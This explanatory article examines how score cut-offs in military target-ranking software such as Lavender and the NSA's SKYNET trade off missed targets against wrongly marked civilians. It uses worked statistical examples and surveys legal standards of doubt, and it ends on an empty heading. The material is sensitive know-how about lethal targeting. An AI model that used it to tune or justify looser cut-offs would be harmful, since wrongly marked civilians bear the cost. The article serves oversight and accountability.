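# How score cut-offs in military target-ranking systems slip when commanders demand more targets

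## What a target-ranking system does and where its cut-off sits

A target-ranking system is military software that scores each person, building or object in a large set by how closely it resembles targets the force already knows. Someone chooses a cut-off, and every case that scores at or above it goes forward as a suspected target. Such software is a kind of decision support system, a program that sorts information and makes recommendations while a person formally decides.

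Armed forces want these systems because phones, drones, satellites and intercepts yield more material than analysts can read, and because a force in a long air campaign can run out of targets. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia writes that the Israeli air force used to exhaust its known targets after a few weeks of fighting, and that Israel set up a targeting directorate in 2019 to build a bank of them in advance. Software also makes this work much faster. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

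The systems differ in what they score. According to press reports, Israel's Lavender ranks people and its Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings, while computer-vision models in the American company Palantir's MetaConstellation detect objects such as vehicles in images. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that a criticism of one such system may not hold for another. The warning applies here because an analyst can check a suspected tank by looking at the picture, but membership of an armed group has no fixed appearance, so both the score and the check on it rest on indirect signs.

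A legal adviser deciding whether to clear such a system needs much the same facts as an investigator explaining a strike that went wrong, an inspector reading the system's logs, or a legislator writing rules for it. They need to know what the score measures, who set the cut-off and on what evidence, whether it changed, how many people were wrongly flagged because of each change, and whether anyone caught those errors later in the process.

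### One case from data to strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, follows a fictional man called Christo through a simplified kill chain built from techniques that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. An army is watching a disused community centre where its software has noticed unusual truck traffic. A phone enters the area and sends a text, and a machine translation of the text contains the words "launching soon". Telecoms records link the phone to Christo, who is 30.

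The army already holds data on all residents, including Christo. The software extracts features from this data, which are measurable signs it can compare across people: about 30% of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he made six calls to its members in two weeks, and cameras recorded him near one of its bases three times. The software combines these features into a score from 1 to 10 for how likely he is to belong to that army. Christo scores seven, which just meets the cut-off for being classed as a member.

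An analyst then reviews the rating. The threat looks imminent, so the analyst has three minutes. The analyst cannot read the dialect of Christo's posts, skips part of the evidence and confirms the rating. Command sends a drone, whose software reports trucks, crates and men of military age, and the analyst recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

Formal procedures have more steps. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), staffs keep a new entry on a candidate list until they have validated it. They estimate the accidental casualties and damage an attack might cause, and they must make a legal assessment before any engagement. The Israeli military describes a similar sequence in IDF (2024), a public statement it last updated in October 2026. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, other professionals contribute legal, operational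 and humanitarian assessments, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

After classifying someone as a target, a force still has to find that person, and Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that it can make a second mistake in doing so. A soldier who meets a uniformed enemy only has to classify him, but a force working from a ranked list must also establish later that the man at a given address is the man on the list. A strict cut-off does not protect against this second mistake. Human Rights Watch considers a mobile phone an unreliable proxy for its owner, especially in war, when people change devices and numbers in a hurry.

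The cut-off sits between the scoring and the first human look at the case, and its importance is disputed. The IDF holds that its tools merely direct an analyst's attention and can never be the sole basis for identifying a target. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) cites, call them "a very preliminary" part of the process. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) cites anonymous intelligence officers who said that early in the Gaza war they had in effect to treat Lavender's output as an order. The same cut-off could therefore have different effects depending on which account is right. If the official account is right, lowering it mostly gives analysts more wrong names to clear away. If the officers are right, many of those wrong names reach the strike list.

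### What the score measures

Human Rights Watch concluded from a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer that Lavender, or another tool built on the same technology, uses positive unlabelled learning. In this method, engineers give an algorithm the records of people they believe to be militants, along with the records of a large population whose status is unknown. The algorithm finds the features that distinguish the first group and scores everyone else by how closely they match. The method doesn't need a list of confirmed civilians, which makes the system easier to build but also makes its mistakes harder to count.

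Few of the features themselves make a person a lawful target. Wolf separates legally determinative features, such as carrying munitions for an armed group, from proxy features, which only tend to accompany them. A uniform is usually a very good proxy. Where fighters wear no uniform, a force has to combine many weak proxies. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit suggests, as proxies, membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequent changes of phone and address. In Wolf's made-up example, someone who shows all ten of a set of proxies might have a 90% probability of being a real target. With nine, the probability might be 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight, 70%. Any cut-off below a perfect match accepts some of these weaker combinations.

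Public descriptions of Lavender do not consistently distinguish between how likely a person is to be a militant and how similar that person is to known militants. +972 Magazine reports from its sources that the rating of 1 to 100 expresses likelihood. The same article describes lecture slides on which a machine of this type rates people by similarity. A militant's brother may phone the same people, live at the same address and score very high, and the score would be an accurate measure of similarity even if he were not a militant.

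A score is therefore only a ranking at first. A case at 80 resembles the known examples more than a case at 70 does. Scores become probabilities only after somebody calibrates them, which means gathering scored cases whose true answer is known and checking that about 80% of those that scored about 80 were right. If not, they have to adjust the scale until that holds.

Uncalibrated scores can be far from a system's actual accuracy. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes software that classifies surface defects in industrial products. In a test on 270 samples, 223 scored between 60% and 90%, with an average of about 80%, but the software had classified all of them correctly, so the scores were too low. Its designers had set the cut-off for automatic acceptance at 90% without systematically searching for the best value, and as a result 88% of the samples went to a human inspector. A military system's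 scores could instead be too high.

People sometimes mistake a weaker check for calibration. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a paper on a detector of machine-written peer reviews, describes the detector's scores as well calibrated and reports that they average 0.91 for correct answers and 0.72 for wrong ones. That gap shows that a higher score is better evidence, but it does not by itself show that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Calibration can also lapse when conditions change. If frequent changes of address raise a score, and bombing then drives half a city from its homes, a given score no longer corresponds to the same probability as before.

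### A hundred cases

Suppose a force scores 100 people, of whom 10 are real targets. The base rate, the share of real targets among everyone scored, is 10%. The force first sets its cut-off at 80 and later lowers it to 60.

| | Cut-off at 80 | Cut-off at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| People marked | 8 | 20 |
| Real targets among them | 6 | 9 |
| False positives (marked, but not targets) | 2 | 11 |
| Precision (share of marked people who are real targets) | 75% | 45% |
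| Recall (share of all real targets marked) | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate (share of all non-targets marked) | 2% | 12% |

The lower cut-off finds three more real targets and wrongly marks nine more people, so one in four of the twelve people it adds is a real target. This precision among the added cases is the figure to ask for when somebody proposes a change. The overall precision of 45% makes the change look better than it is, because it includes the six real targets that the old cut-off had already found.

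The term "false positive rate" needs care in any document because it can refer to two different measures. Wolf at one point defines it as the share of non-targets classified as targets, but in his worked examples it is the share of marked cases that are wrong. At the cut-off of 80, the first measure gives about 2% (two of the 90 non-targets) and the second gives 25% (two of the eight people marked), so an official could report a 2% error rate for a list on which a quarter of the names are wrong.

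The example also shows why anyone would want to lower the cut-off. Operational tempo is the rate at which a force plans and carries out actions, measured here as the number of targets it finds, approves or strikes per day. At a tempo of four strikes a day, a list of eight names lasts two days and a list of twenty lasts five.

A force can loosen its standard without changing the software. If analysts who used to require two independent sources for each name start accepting one, the effective cut-off, meaning the strength of evidence that suffices in practice, has fallen even though the screen still shows 80. Drift means lowering the written or effective cut-off in steps that nobody has justified with new evidence about errors. Some reductions are sound and so don't count as drift. The factory's designers, for example, had results showing that they could have cut the figure from 90% to 60%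 without letting through any misclassified test sample.

### Who counts as a target

All these percentages depend on how people define a target. NATO doctrine defines it as any area, structure, object, person or group against which the alliance can use a lethal or non-lethal capability, including people whose attitudes it only hopes to change. The United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower. The NATO doctrine also warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack. For strikes, the IDF applies a legal definition that covers members of an organised armed group, people who take a direct part in hostilities, and objects that make an effective contribution to military action.

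Somebody then has to turn a definition like that into training examples. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that its members used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. The claim rests on this one anonymous source. If it is right, the software will rate other civil defence workers highly, and a test against the same labels will count each of them as a success. Reported accuracy therefore means little without the definition behind it. Widening the definition also lengthens the list of names, much as lowering the cut-off does, but a log of cut-off values would not record the change.

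### Three settings that share a vocabulary

Reporting on these systems uses "threshold" and "cut-off" for two different settings. The identity cut-off concerns whether a person is a real target. The collateral limit is how many civilian deaths a force will accept in a strike on a target. American forces called their collateral limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), from the Dutch security institute HCSS, takes that term as an example of how numbers come to crowd out humanitarian concerns. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World also means the collateral limit when it writes of a fluctuating "threshold for acceptable civilian casualties". A force loosens its rules by lowering the identity cut-off or by raising the collateral limit.

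The third setting is rank, or how senior a real member of an armed group must be to be worth a strike. Sources told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the Israeli army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, but that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 it made every operative of the group's military wing a target. They said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and more than 100 for some commanders. The Israeli military denies using fixed allowances and says it assesses each strike individually. Peter Gersten, a US general, said the American limit in an earlier war was 30 civilian deaths for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

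A force can change the score cut-off, the minimum rank or the collateral limit separately, so an investigator who reads that it "lowered the threshold" has to find out which one. The effects of these changes combine. Lowering the minimum rank turns a list of dozens into one of tens of thousands, too many for officers to research one by one, so they rely on the score instead. The collateral limit then determines how many bystanders a strike on a wrongly identified person can kill. If the marked man is a civilian and the limit is 15, one strike within the rules can kill sixteen civilians, and the commander who approved it will have weighed fifteen of those deaths against a military gain that did not exist.

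## Working out how many people are wrongly marked at a given cut-off

The precision of a target list depends on three of the measures already introduced: the base rate b, the recall R and the false positive rate F, here always the share of non-targets that the system marks. Out of everyone scored, a share bR are real targets on the list and a share (1 − b)F are non-targets on the list. Precision is the real targets' part of the total:

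precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

In the earlier example of 100 people, with the cut-off at 80, b is 10%, R is 60% and F is 2.2%. Precision is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%.

Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the formula from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The formula is easier to use by hand when written as odds. The odds that a marked person is a real target equal the odds in the whole population multiplied by R/F. In the same example, the population odds are 1 to 9 and R/F is 27, so the odds for a marked person are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, as before.

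The odds form shows that if only one person in a thousand is a target, R/F has to be about 1,000 before even half the list is right. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) notes that even extremely accurate software for screening travellers flags many innocent people if it screens everybody. The study estimates that a false positive rate of 12.7% would be justifiable in air travel, and calculates that the European Union would then need capacity for about 140,000 manual checks a day.

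### An invented population of a million

In this invented example, a force scores 30,000 members of an armed group and 1,000,000 non-members, so the base rate (the share of people scored who are members) is about 2.9%. Members score 2.5 on average and non-members score 0. Within each group, scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the group score within one point of its average.

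A table of the normal distribution gives the share of each group above any cut-off. A cut-off of 3.0 is half a point above the members' average, so 30.9% of members score higher. It is three points above the non-members' average, so only 0.135% of them score higher. Multiplying these shares by the size of each group gives 9,256 members and 1,350 non-members above the cut-off. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

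| Cut-off | Members marked | Non-members marked | Precision | Precision of the added cases | Chance that a person exactly at the cut-off is a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 9,256 | 1,350 | 87% | – | 70% |
| 2.5 | 15,000 | 6,210 | 71% | 54% | 41% |
| 2.0 | 20,744 | 22,750 | 48% | 26% | 16% |

Each half-point reduction in the cut-off roughly doubles the list and adds 5,744 members, but the number of non-members added rises sharply. Lowering the cut-off from 3.0 to 2.5 adds 4,860 non-members, so 54% of the added people are members. Lowering it again to 2.0 adds 16,540 non-members, so only 26% of the added people are members.

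Some commonly quoted figures barely change when the cut-off is lowered. Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,030,000 people whom the system classifies correctly, is 97.9% at a cut-off of 3.0 and 96.9% at 2.0. Software that marked nobody would reach 97.1%. An official could truthfully say that accuracy had fallen by one percentage point, even though the number of wrongly marked people had risen from 1,350 to 22,750.

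Precision can also fall sharply when the cut-off doesn't change. Suppose the force uses the same software and cut-off of 3.0 in a region with 3,000 members for every million non-members. The system now marks 926 members and still marks 1,350 non-members, so precision is 41%. Or suppose the force is dealing with the original population, but wartime displacement spreads out the civilians' scores. If the standard deviation of non-members' scores rises from 1 to 1.2, the number of non-members above 3.0 rises from 1,350 to 6,210, and precision drops to 60%.

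### The ROC curve and the people at the bar

Engineers usually show the trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They plot recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis as they lower the cut-off from the highest possible score to the lowest. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the system marks nobody, and ends in the top right, where it marks everybody. In the invented example, it climbs steeply and then flattens, with recall of 31% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 50% at 0.6% and 69% at 2.3%.

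Sameni points out that the shape of the ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, whereas precision does. A buyer therefore can't tell from a manufacturer's ROC curve alone, even an accurate one, how many names on a list will be wrong. The area under the curve, a popular single-number summary, has the same limitation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target outscores a randomly chosen non-target, which in the example is 96% whatever the cut-off and however rare the members are.

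The curve does show clearly how the average person on the list differs from the last person let onto it. A straight line from the bottom left corner to the point for the cut-off of 3.0 has a slope of R/F, here 229. Multiplying this by the population odds of 30,000 to 1,000,000 gives odds of 6.9 to 1, or the 87% in the table, which is the average over everyone marked.

The chance that a person who scores exactly 3.0 is a member depends on the slope of the curve itself at that point. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that this slope equals the score's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among members than among civilians. At 3.0 the ratio is 79. Multiplying it by the population odds gives odds of 2.4 to 1, or about a 70% chance that the person is a member. About three in ten people who score exactly 3.0 are therefore wrongly marked,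 compared with 13% of the whole list. A person who scores about 2.65 is as likely to be a civilian as a member.

Real scores seldom follow neat bell curves, so the exact percentages apply only to this example. But whenever a higher score is better evidence, people at the cut-off are less likely to be correctly marked than the average person on the list. This is because the curve flattens as the cut-off falls, so its slope at any point is lower than that of the line from the corner to that point. The size of the gap depends on the shapes of the two distributions near the cut-off, and an average measured at one cut-off gives almost no information about those shapes. If precision is 87% at a cut-off of 3.0, it could be 80% among the next people in line, or 20%.

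The same problem arises in laboratories that test thousands of hypotheses at once and follow up the promising ones. A standard procedure keeps the expected share of false leads on the whole list below a chosen level. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, reran simulations of this procedure with the level set at 5% and found settings in which the last result admitted to the list was false more than 30% of the time. They recommend that anyone choosing a threshold consider the share of false leads among the cases that changing it would add or remove.

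An investigator can't work out the cut-off from how often a list was right, either. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a hypothetical case in which police search "blue" drivers who have at least a 25% chance of guilt, but "red" drivers only if the chance is at least 30%. Searches of blue drivers still succeed more often, because the blue drivers searched are more likely to be guilty on average. Anyone looking only at success rates would wrongly conclude that police were stricter about searching blue drivers. Similarly, in the invented target-list example, with 85,000 members in the population instead of 30,000, a cut-off of 2.5 also gives a precision of 87%. Two monthly lists can therefore be equally accurate even if the cut-off changed between them.

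### Measuring precision on a sample

No force knows the true status of everyone on its list, so it has to estimate precision by checking some of them. Suppose that it draws 300 names at random from the list at 3.0, a check of roughly the kind +972 Magazine's sources describe behind the 90% accuracy figure for Lavender, and finds that 261 are members. The estimate is 87%. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to the luck of the draw, is

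√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured precision and n the number of people checked. Here it comes to 1.9 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so the true figure probably lies between 83% and 91%. On a list of 10,606 names, that is the difference between roughly 1,000 wrongly marked people and 1,800.

That is reasonably precise for an average, but much less useful for judging people near the cut-off. In the example, only about 40 of the 300 would score between 3.0 and 3.1. If 29 of those 40 were members, the estimate for people near the cut-off would be 73%, with a range from 59% to 86%. The force could not tell whether the people it marked in that group were members nearly as often as the average or only slightly more than half the time. And none of the 300 scores below 3.0, so even a perfect check of them would not show how many people would be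 wrongly marked if the cut-off fell to 2.5. To find out, the force has to draw a new sample from the people between 2.5 and 3.0 and investigate them before it marks anyone in that band as a target.

Checking the list also leaves the false positive rate unknown, because that rate is the share of all non-targets whom the software marks, and most non-targets are not on the list. Measuring it requires testing the software on a large set of people whom the force knows to be civilians. Even if the software marks none of 300 known civilians, a true rate of 1% could still produce that result about one time in twenty. At that rate, the software would wrongly mark 10,000 people in a population of a million non-members.

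These calculations assume that the checkers get the right answer. Suppose they confirm every real member but also wrongly confirm one in three non-members. They would then pass 13 of the 39 non-members in the sample and report 274 correct out of 300, or 91%. At a cut-off of 2.0, where the true precision is 48%, the same checkers would report 65%. Their overestimate grows from 4 percentage points to 17 as the cut-off comes down, because the looser list contains a larger share of non-members for them to misjudge. Their report would therefore understate how far precision had fallen.

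Checking more names doesn't cure this. A bigger sample only narrows the range around the wrong figure. If somebody knows the share e of non-members whom the checkers wrongly confirm, and the checkers confirm all real members, the measured precision m can be corrected:

true precision = (m − e) / (1 − e)

With m at 91.3% and e at one third, this gives back the 87%. But e is hard to measure, and it may well be high when the checkers rely on the same intercepts or the same loose definition as the software. One way to estimate e is to include known civilians in the sample without telling the checkers who they are.

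### SKYNET: a published trade-off

Hardly any military or intelligence service publishes these rates, but Edward Snowden leaked slides that give them for SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that ranked phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of phones carried by al-Qaeda couriers. The slides, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), date from June 2012, and The Intercept (2015) published them with an article.

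The analysts used call metadata, the records of which phone contacted which, when and near which mast. They scored about 55 million "selectors" (phone identifiers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. They had seven courier phones as known targets. They trained the software on six of them, scored the seventh, and repeated this until each phone had been held back once. For non-targets, they took 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. They then reported the false positive rate at the cut-off where the software missed half the couriers (a recall of 50%).

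The simplest method, which scored each phone by its distance from the couriers' average behaviour, had a false positive rate of 20% at best. A random forest, an algorithm that combines the votes of many decision trees, lowered the rate to 0.18%, and to 0.008% with extra training examples. The slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were, so the last two columns below use two guesses.

| Method | False positive rate at 50% recall | Phones wrongly marked among 55 million | Precision if couriers have 1,000 phones | Precision if couriers have 10,000 phones |
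|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the couriers' average | 20% | 11,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Random forest, extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% | 53% |

Even at the lowest rate, couriers would have to own about 8,800 of the phones for half the marked ones to be theirs. *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) does the same multiplication and gives a figure of up to 99,000 Pakistanis wrongly labelled as terrorists. That figure counts phone identifiers, so somebody with three SIM cards may appear three times. This doesn't undermine the paper's broader point that 0.008% would be an exceptionally good rate for a spam filter, where a mistake means someone misses an email.

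The 0.008% rate is also less certain than it looks, because it amounts to only 8 of the 100,000 test phones. With so few cases, the result is compatible with a true rate of about 3.5 to 16 per 100,000, or 1,900 to 8,700 phones among 55 million. The recall is even less certain because it is based on only seven phones. A miss rate of exactly one half is impossible with seven phones without some interpolation, and a test that finds four of seven couriers is compatible with a true recall of 18% to 90%.

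The results also depended on which non-targets the analysts used for comparison. Early experiments with the simplest method had produced an equal error rate of 10% to 20% (the rate at the cut-off where the share of non-targets wrongly marked equals the share of couriers missed). When the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan, performance became "much worse", according to the slides. This is as would be expected, because couriers are harder to distinguish from other people who travel the same roads than from a mixed group of phone users.

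The labels may be wrong in both directions. If the 100,000 random phones included a real courier or two, the test counted them as false alarms, which would matter with only eight alarms in total. The extra examples that lowered the rate to 0.008% may also have included people who were not couriers. To find these examples, analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracted the mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. Appearing in such a report does not make someone a courier, and filtering by travel pattern favours the behaviour the software was learning to score. In the same slides, the extra examples made results slightly worse on another measure, the mean reciprocal rank, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure averages one divided by each held-back courier's place in the ranking.

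The analysts then ran the software on all 55 million phones. Of the 100 highest-scoring phones, 6 were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had them under surveillance. A random 100 would have contained 0.13 on average, which is the basis for the 46-fold improvement advertised in the slides. The improvement is real, but the test provides no information about the other 94 phones. Some may have belonged to couriers nobody had noticed, and others to people who travelled a lot. The known suspects were not all couriers either. On the visible part of the list, The Intercept found members of Pakistan's own spy agency and an entry that read only "Sikh Extremist".

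Of the top 500 phones, 21 were tasked. That means 15 of the 400 phones ranked below the top 100 were tasked, or just under 4%, compared with 6% in the first hundred. The counts are too small to rule out chance, but the drop is in the direction that theory predicts. At the cut-off behind the 0.008% rate, the list would contain at least 4,400 phones, and the slides include no check on entries that far down.

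One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has "absolutely" denied. He already had a number on a terrorism watch list, so The Intercept infers that the government had identified him as a member before SKYNET did. If his denial is true, he is a false positive, but any test against the agency's own records would count him as correctly identified. Hosni and Vulpiani observe that he certainly was "linked" to al-Qaeda, as any reporter covering the group would be, and that an algorithm using phone records probably can't distinguish that kind of link from membership.

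Outside experts objected more to the testing than to the algorithm. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told the magazine that such a small training set risked overly optimistic results. The slides' own summary describes the results as preliminary, which is consistent with both criticisms.

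The number of people wrongly marked does not show how much harm the errors did. A 2016 Ars Technica article drew on these slides to suggest that many of the people the United States had killed on the basis of metadata may have been innocent. No public source shows that a SKYNET score alone triggered a strike, or that the NSA ever applied the tested cut-off to the whole population. A second NSA slide deck, *SKYNET*, published by The Intercept in 2015, lists the courier models as one input among many, alongside travel routes, SIM swapping and shared contacts, and includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes it as unlikely that such a programme selected targets by itself, and much more likely that it supplied results to analysts and commanders who also had other intelligence.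 The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the results.

Zaidan argued in court that SKYNET's result had put him on the American "Kill List" of people whom the government may kill or capture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the judge let him cite the leaked material but was not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database is also on the Kill List, and found his claim too speculative to proceed. The 4,400 and the 99,000 are therefore estimates of how many phones the software would have wrongly marked at a given setting. How many of their owners were harmed depends on what the analysts did next, which is not publicly known.

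## Deciding where the cut-off should be

Counting errors does not show which cut-off is right. An adviser who calls 2.5 too low for the invented population needs to explain why a higher cut-off would be better, and nobody can tell drift from a sound change unless the original cut-off was justified.

### Weighing the two errors

Decision theory supplies a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a person is a real target, C1 the cost of striking someone who is not, and C2 the cost of missing someone who is. A strike goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p)C1. Holding back has an average cost of pC2. Striking costs less only if

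p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the cut-off is 19/20, or 95%. A ratio of 9 to 1 gives 90%, 3 to 1 gives 75%, and if the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. Someone has to decide how many missed fighters are as bad as one civilian killed by mistake, but they don't have to assign an absolute value to a life, because only the ratio matters.

An investigator can also use the rule in reverse, to work out the ratio that a cut-off implies. The ratio is p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that someone who scores exactly at the cut-off is a member. In the invented population, that chance is 70% at a score of 3.0, so striking at 3.0 makes sense only if a wrong strike is no more than about 2.4 times as bad as a miss. At 2.0 the chance is 16%, and the force is acting as if missing one member were five times as bad as killing a civilian. A commander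 who would readily approve a cut-off of 2.0 might refuse if the request stated that ratio. If a wrong strike were judged 19 times as bad as a miss, the cut-off would be 3.83, where the system marks about 2,750 of the 30,000 members and 64 civilians.

The rule must use a calibrated probability for the person at the cut-off, because the average for the whole list is higher. C2 is the harm from not striking now, which may be far smaller than the harm from never striking. If a force can watch a man for another week and then decide on better evidence, waiting does little harm and the cut-off should be high.

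A cut-off that only sends names to an analyst can be lower than one that triggers a strike, provided the analyst catches mistakes. Suppose the ratio is 19 to 1, and analysts reject 80% of the civilians who reach them while passing every real member. Only one in five of those civilians is then approved, so the ratio for the software's cut-off is 3.8 to 1 and the cut-off is 79%. If the analysts reject only 10% of the civilians, the cut-off rises to 94%. Andersin (2025) similarly writes in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* that the right confidence threshold for face recognition depends partly on whether a human supervises the system. A force that uses human review to justify a low cut-off therefore needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch.

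### What the treaty says about doubt

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the main rules on targeting, sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective.

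Read literally, the first two articles would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, but states have never fought that way. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that the treaty's drafters debated how much doubt was permissible but did not settle the question. The drafters rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until evidence established otherwise. They also rejected a Belgian and British proposal to drop the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act. Governments and expert bodies have since adopted different readings.

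| Source of the reading | Doubt that rules out an attack |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, Spain | Any doubt |
| United Kingdom, France | Substantial doubt, but without overriding a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation |
| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do |
| Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | Enough to make a reasonable attacker hold back |

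The United States has not joined the treaty, and until 2023 the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the earlier manual argued that a presumption could encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The 2023 version reversed this. According to Lawfare, it requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual still doesn't specify how strong that indication must be.

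Legal scholars have not agreed on a number either. Schmitt and Schauss deliberately avoid naming one. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor whose work they summarise, borrows graded standards of proof from US search-and-seizure law. He would accept reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment in a conventional war, probable cause for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians taking part in hostilities. For unconventional targets away from active fighting, he proposes something like clear and convincing proof.

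Adil Haque, a legal philosopher, wants a fixed minimum level of certainty with a sliding scale above it. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), he criticises the prevailing approach, in which the required certainty simply varies with the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, he sets the minimum at a reasonable belief, based on a clear preponderance of reliable evidence, that the target is military. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces this standard with a plain preponderance of the evidence.

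Of these proposals, preponderance comes closest to giving a figure, since lawyers usually take it to mean more likely than not, or just over 50%. Under the cost rule, 50% is the right cut-off only if killing a civilian by mistake is no worse than missing a fighter, so it works better as a minimum than as a normal setting. The 95% in the earlier example comes from assuming that killing a civilian by mistake is 19 times as bad as missing a fighter. Neither an official who says that the law permits 90% nor a critic who says that it demands 95% can cite treaty text for the figure.

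Haque's requirement of reliable evidence rules out some strikes that a percentage cut-off might allow. In September 2015 the American-led coalition bombed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul and killed four people. Intelligence reports had placed the armed group ISIL in an adjacent building. Drones had watched the houses for 95 minutes over three days and filmed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, which the coalition reported as evidence of "access control". But men also open gates at ordinary family homes, and evidence that is equally common among civilians and fighters has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the probability, however much of it an analyst collects. Haque concludes that the disclosed evidence fell below his minimum, though he notes that the coalition withheld parts of the file.

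### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

American forces express their standards in words rather than numbers. In Afghanistan and Iraq, troops needed "positive identification", which their rules defined as reasonable certainty that a proposed target was a legitimate military target. Israel said it applied a standard of reasonable certainty in the 2014 Gaza war.

Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that "reasonable certainty" can mean anything from clear and convincing evidence to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, depending on the circumstances. It quotes John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, who writes that for a high-level command with ample intelligence and time, reasonableness "may very well approach certainty", while a small unit under time pressure needs much less. The article is mainly about strikes away from active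 war zones and cautions that its analysis may apply less well to intense fighting. Still, staff who rank a population from an office, days before any strike, are usually closer to Merriam's high-level command than to his small unit.

"Near certainty" comes from presidential policy on strikes against terrorism suspects outside active war zones. The Obama administration's 2013 standard required near certainty both that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. Donald Trump's first-term policy, the Principles, Standards, and Procedures (PSP), lowered the requirement for the target's presence to reasonable certainty but kept near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. Common Dreams (2021) quotes a New York Times report of exceptions to the civilian-harm requirement, in which rules under the policy kept near certainty for women and children but accepted reasonable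 certainty for civilian men.

Joe Biden replaced the PSP in October 2022. According to Kokotakis (2023), Biden's memorandum required, outside Iraq and Syria, the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants and near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Trump rescinded the memorandum on 30 January 2025 and brought back the PSP, which the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) describes as the policy framework for direct action since then.

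These standards control a score cut-off less than their wording suggests. The PSP's first condition concerns whether a particular approved target is at the location. The published conditions do not explicitly set how certain a force must be that he should have been approved as a target in the first place. The Obama administration left that to military rules of engagement and targeting guidance. A force could therefore be nearly certain that it had found the right man after putting him on the list with only 60% certainty that he belonged there. The Just Security article mentions a stricter reading, under which near certainty that no civilian will die requires near certainty that the target is not a civilian. It does not settle which reading the government follows.

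The PSP also lets the president suspend or modify its requirements for an operation or area. According to the same article, a spokesperson could then truthfully say a strike followed the policy without mentioning the exception. An inspector therefore needs the rules in force for the place and date of the strike as well as the general policy.

### Verifying at every stage

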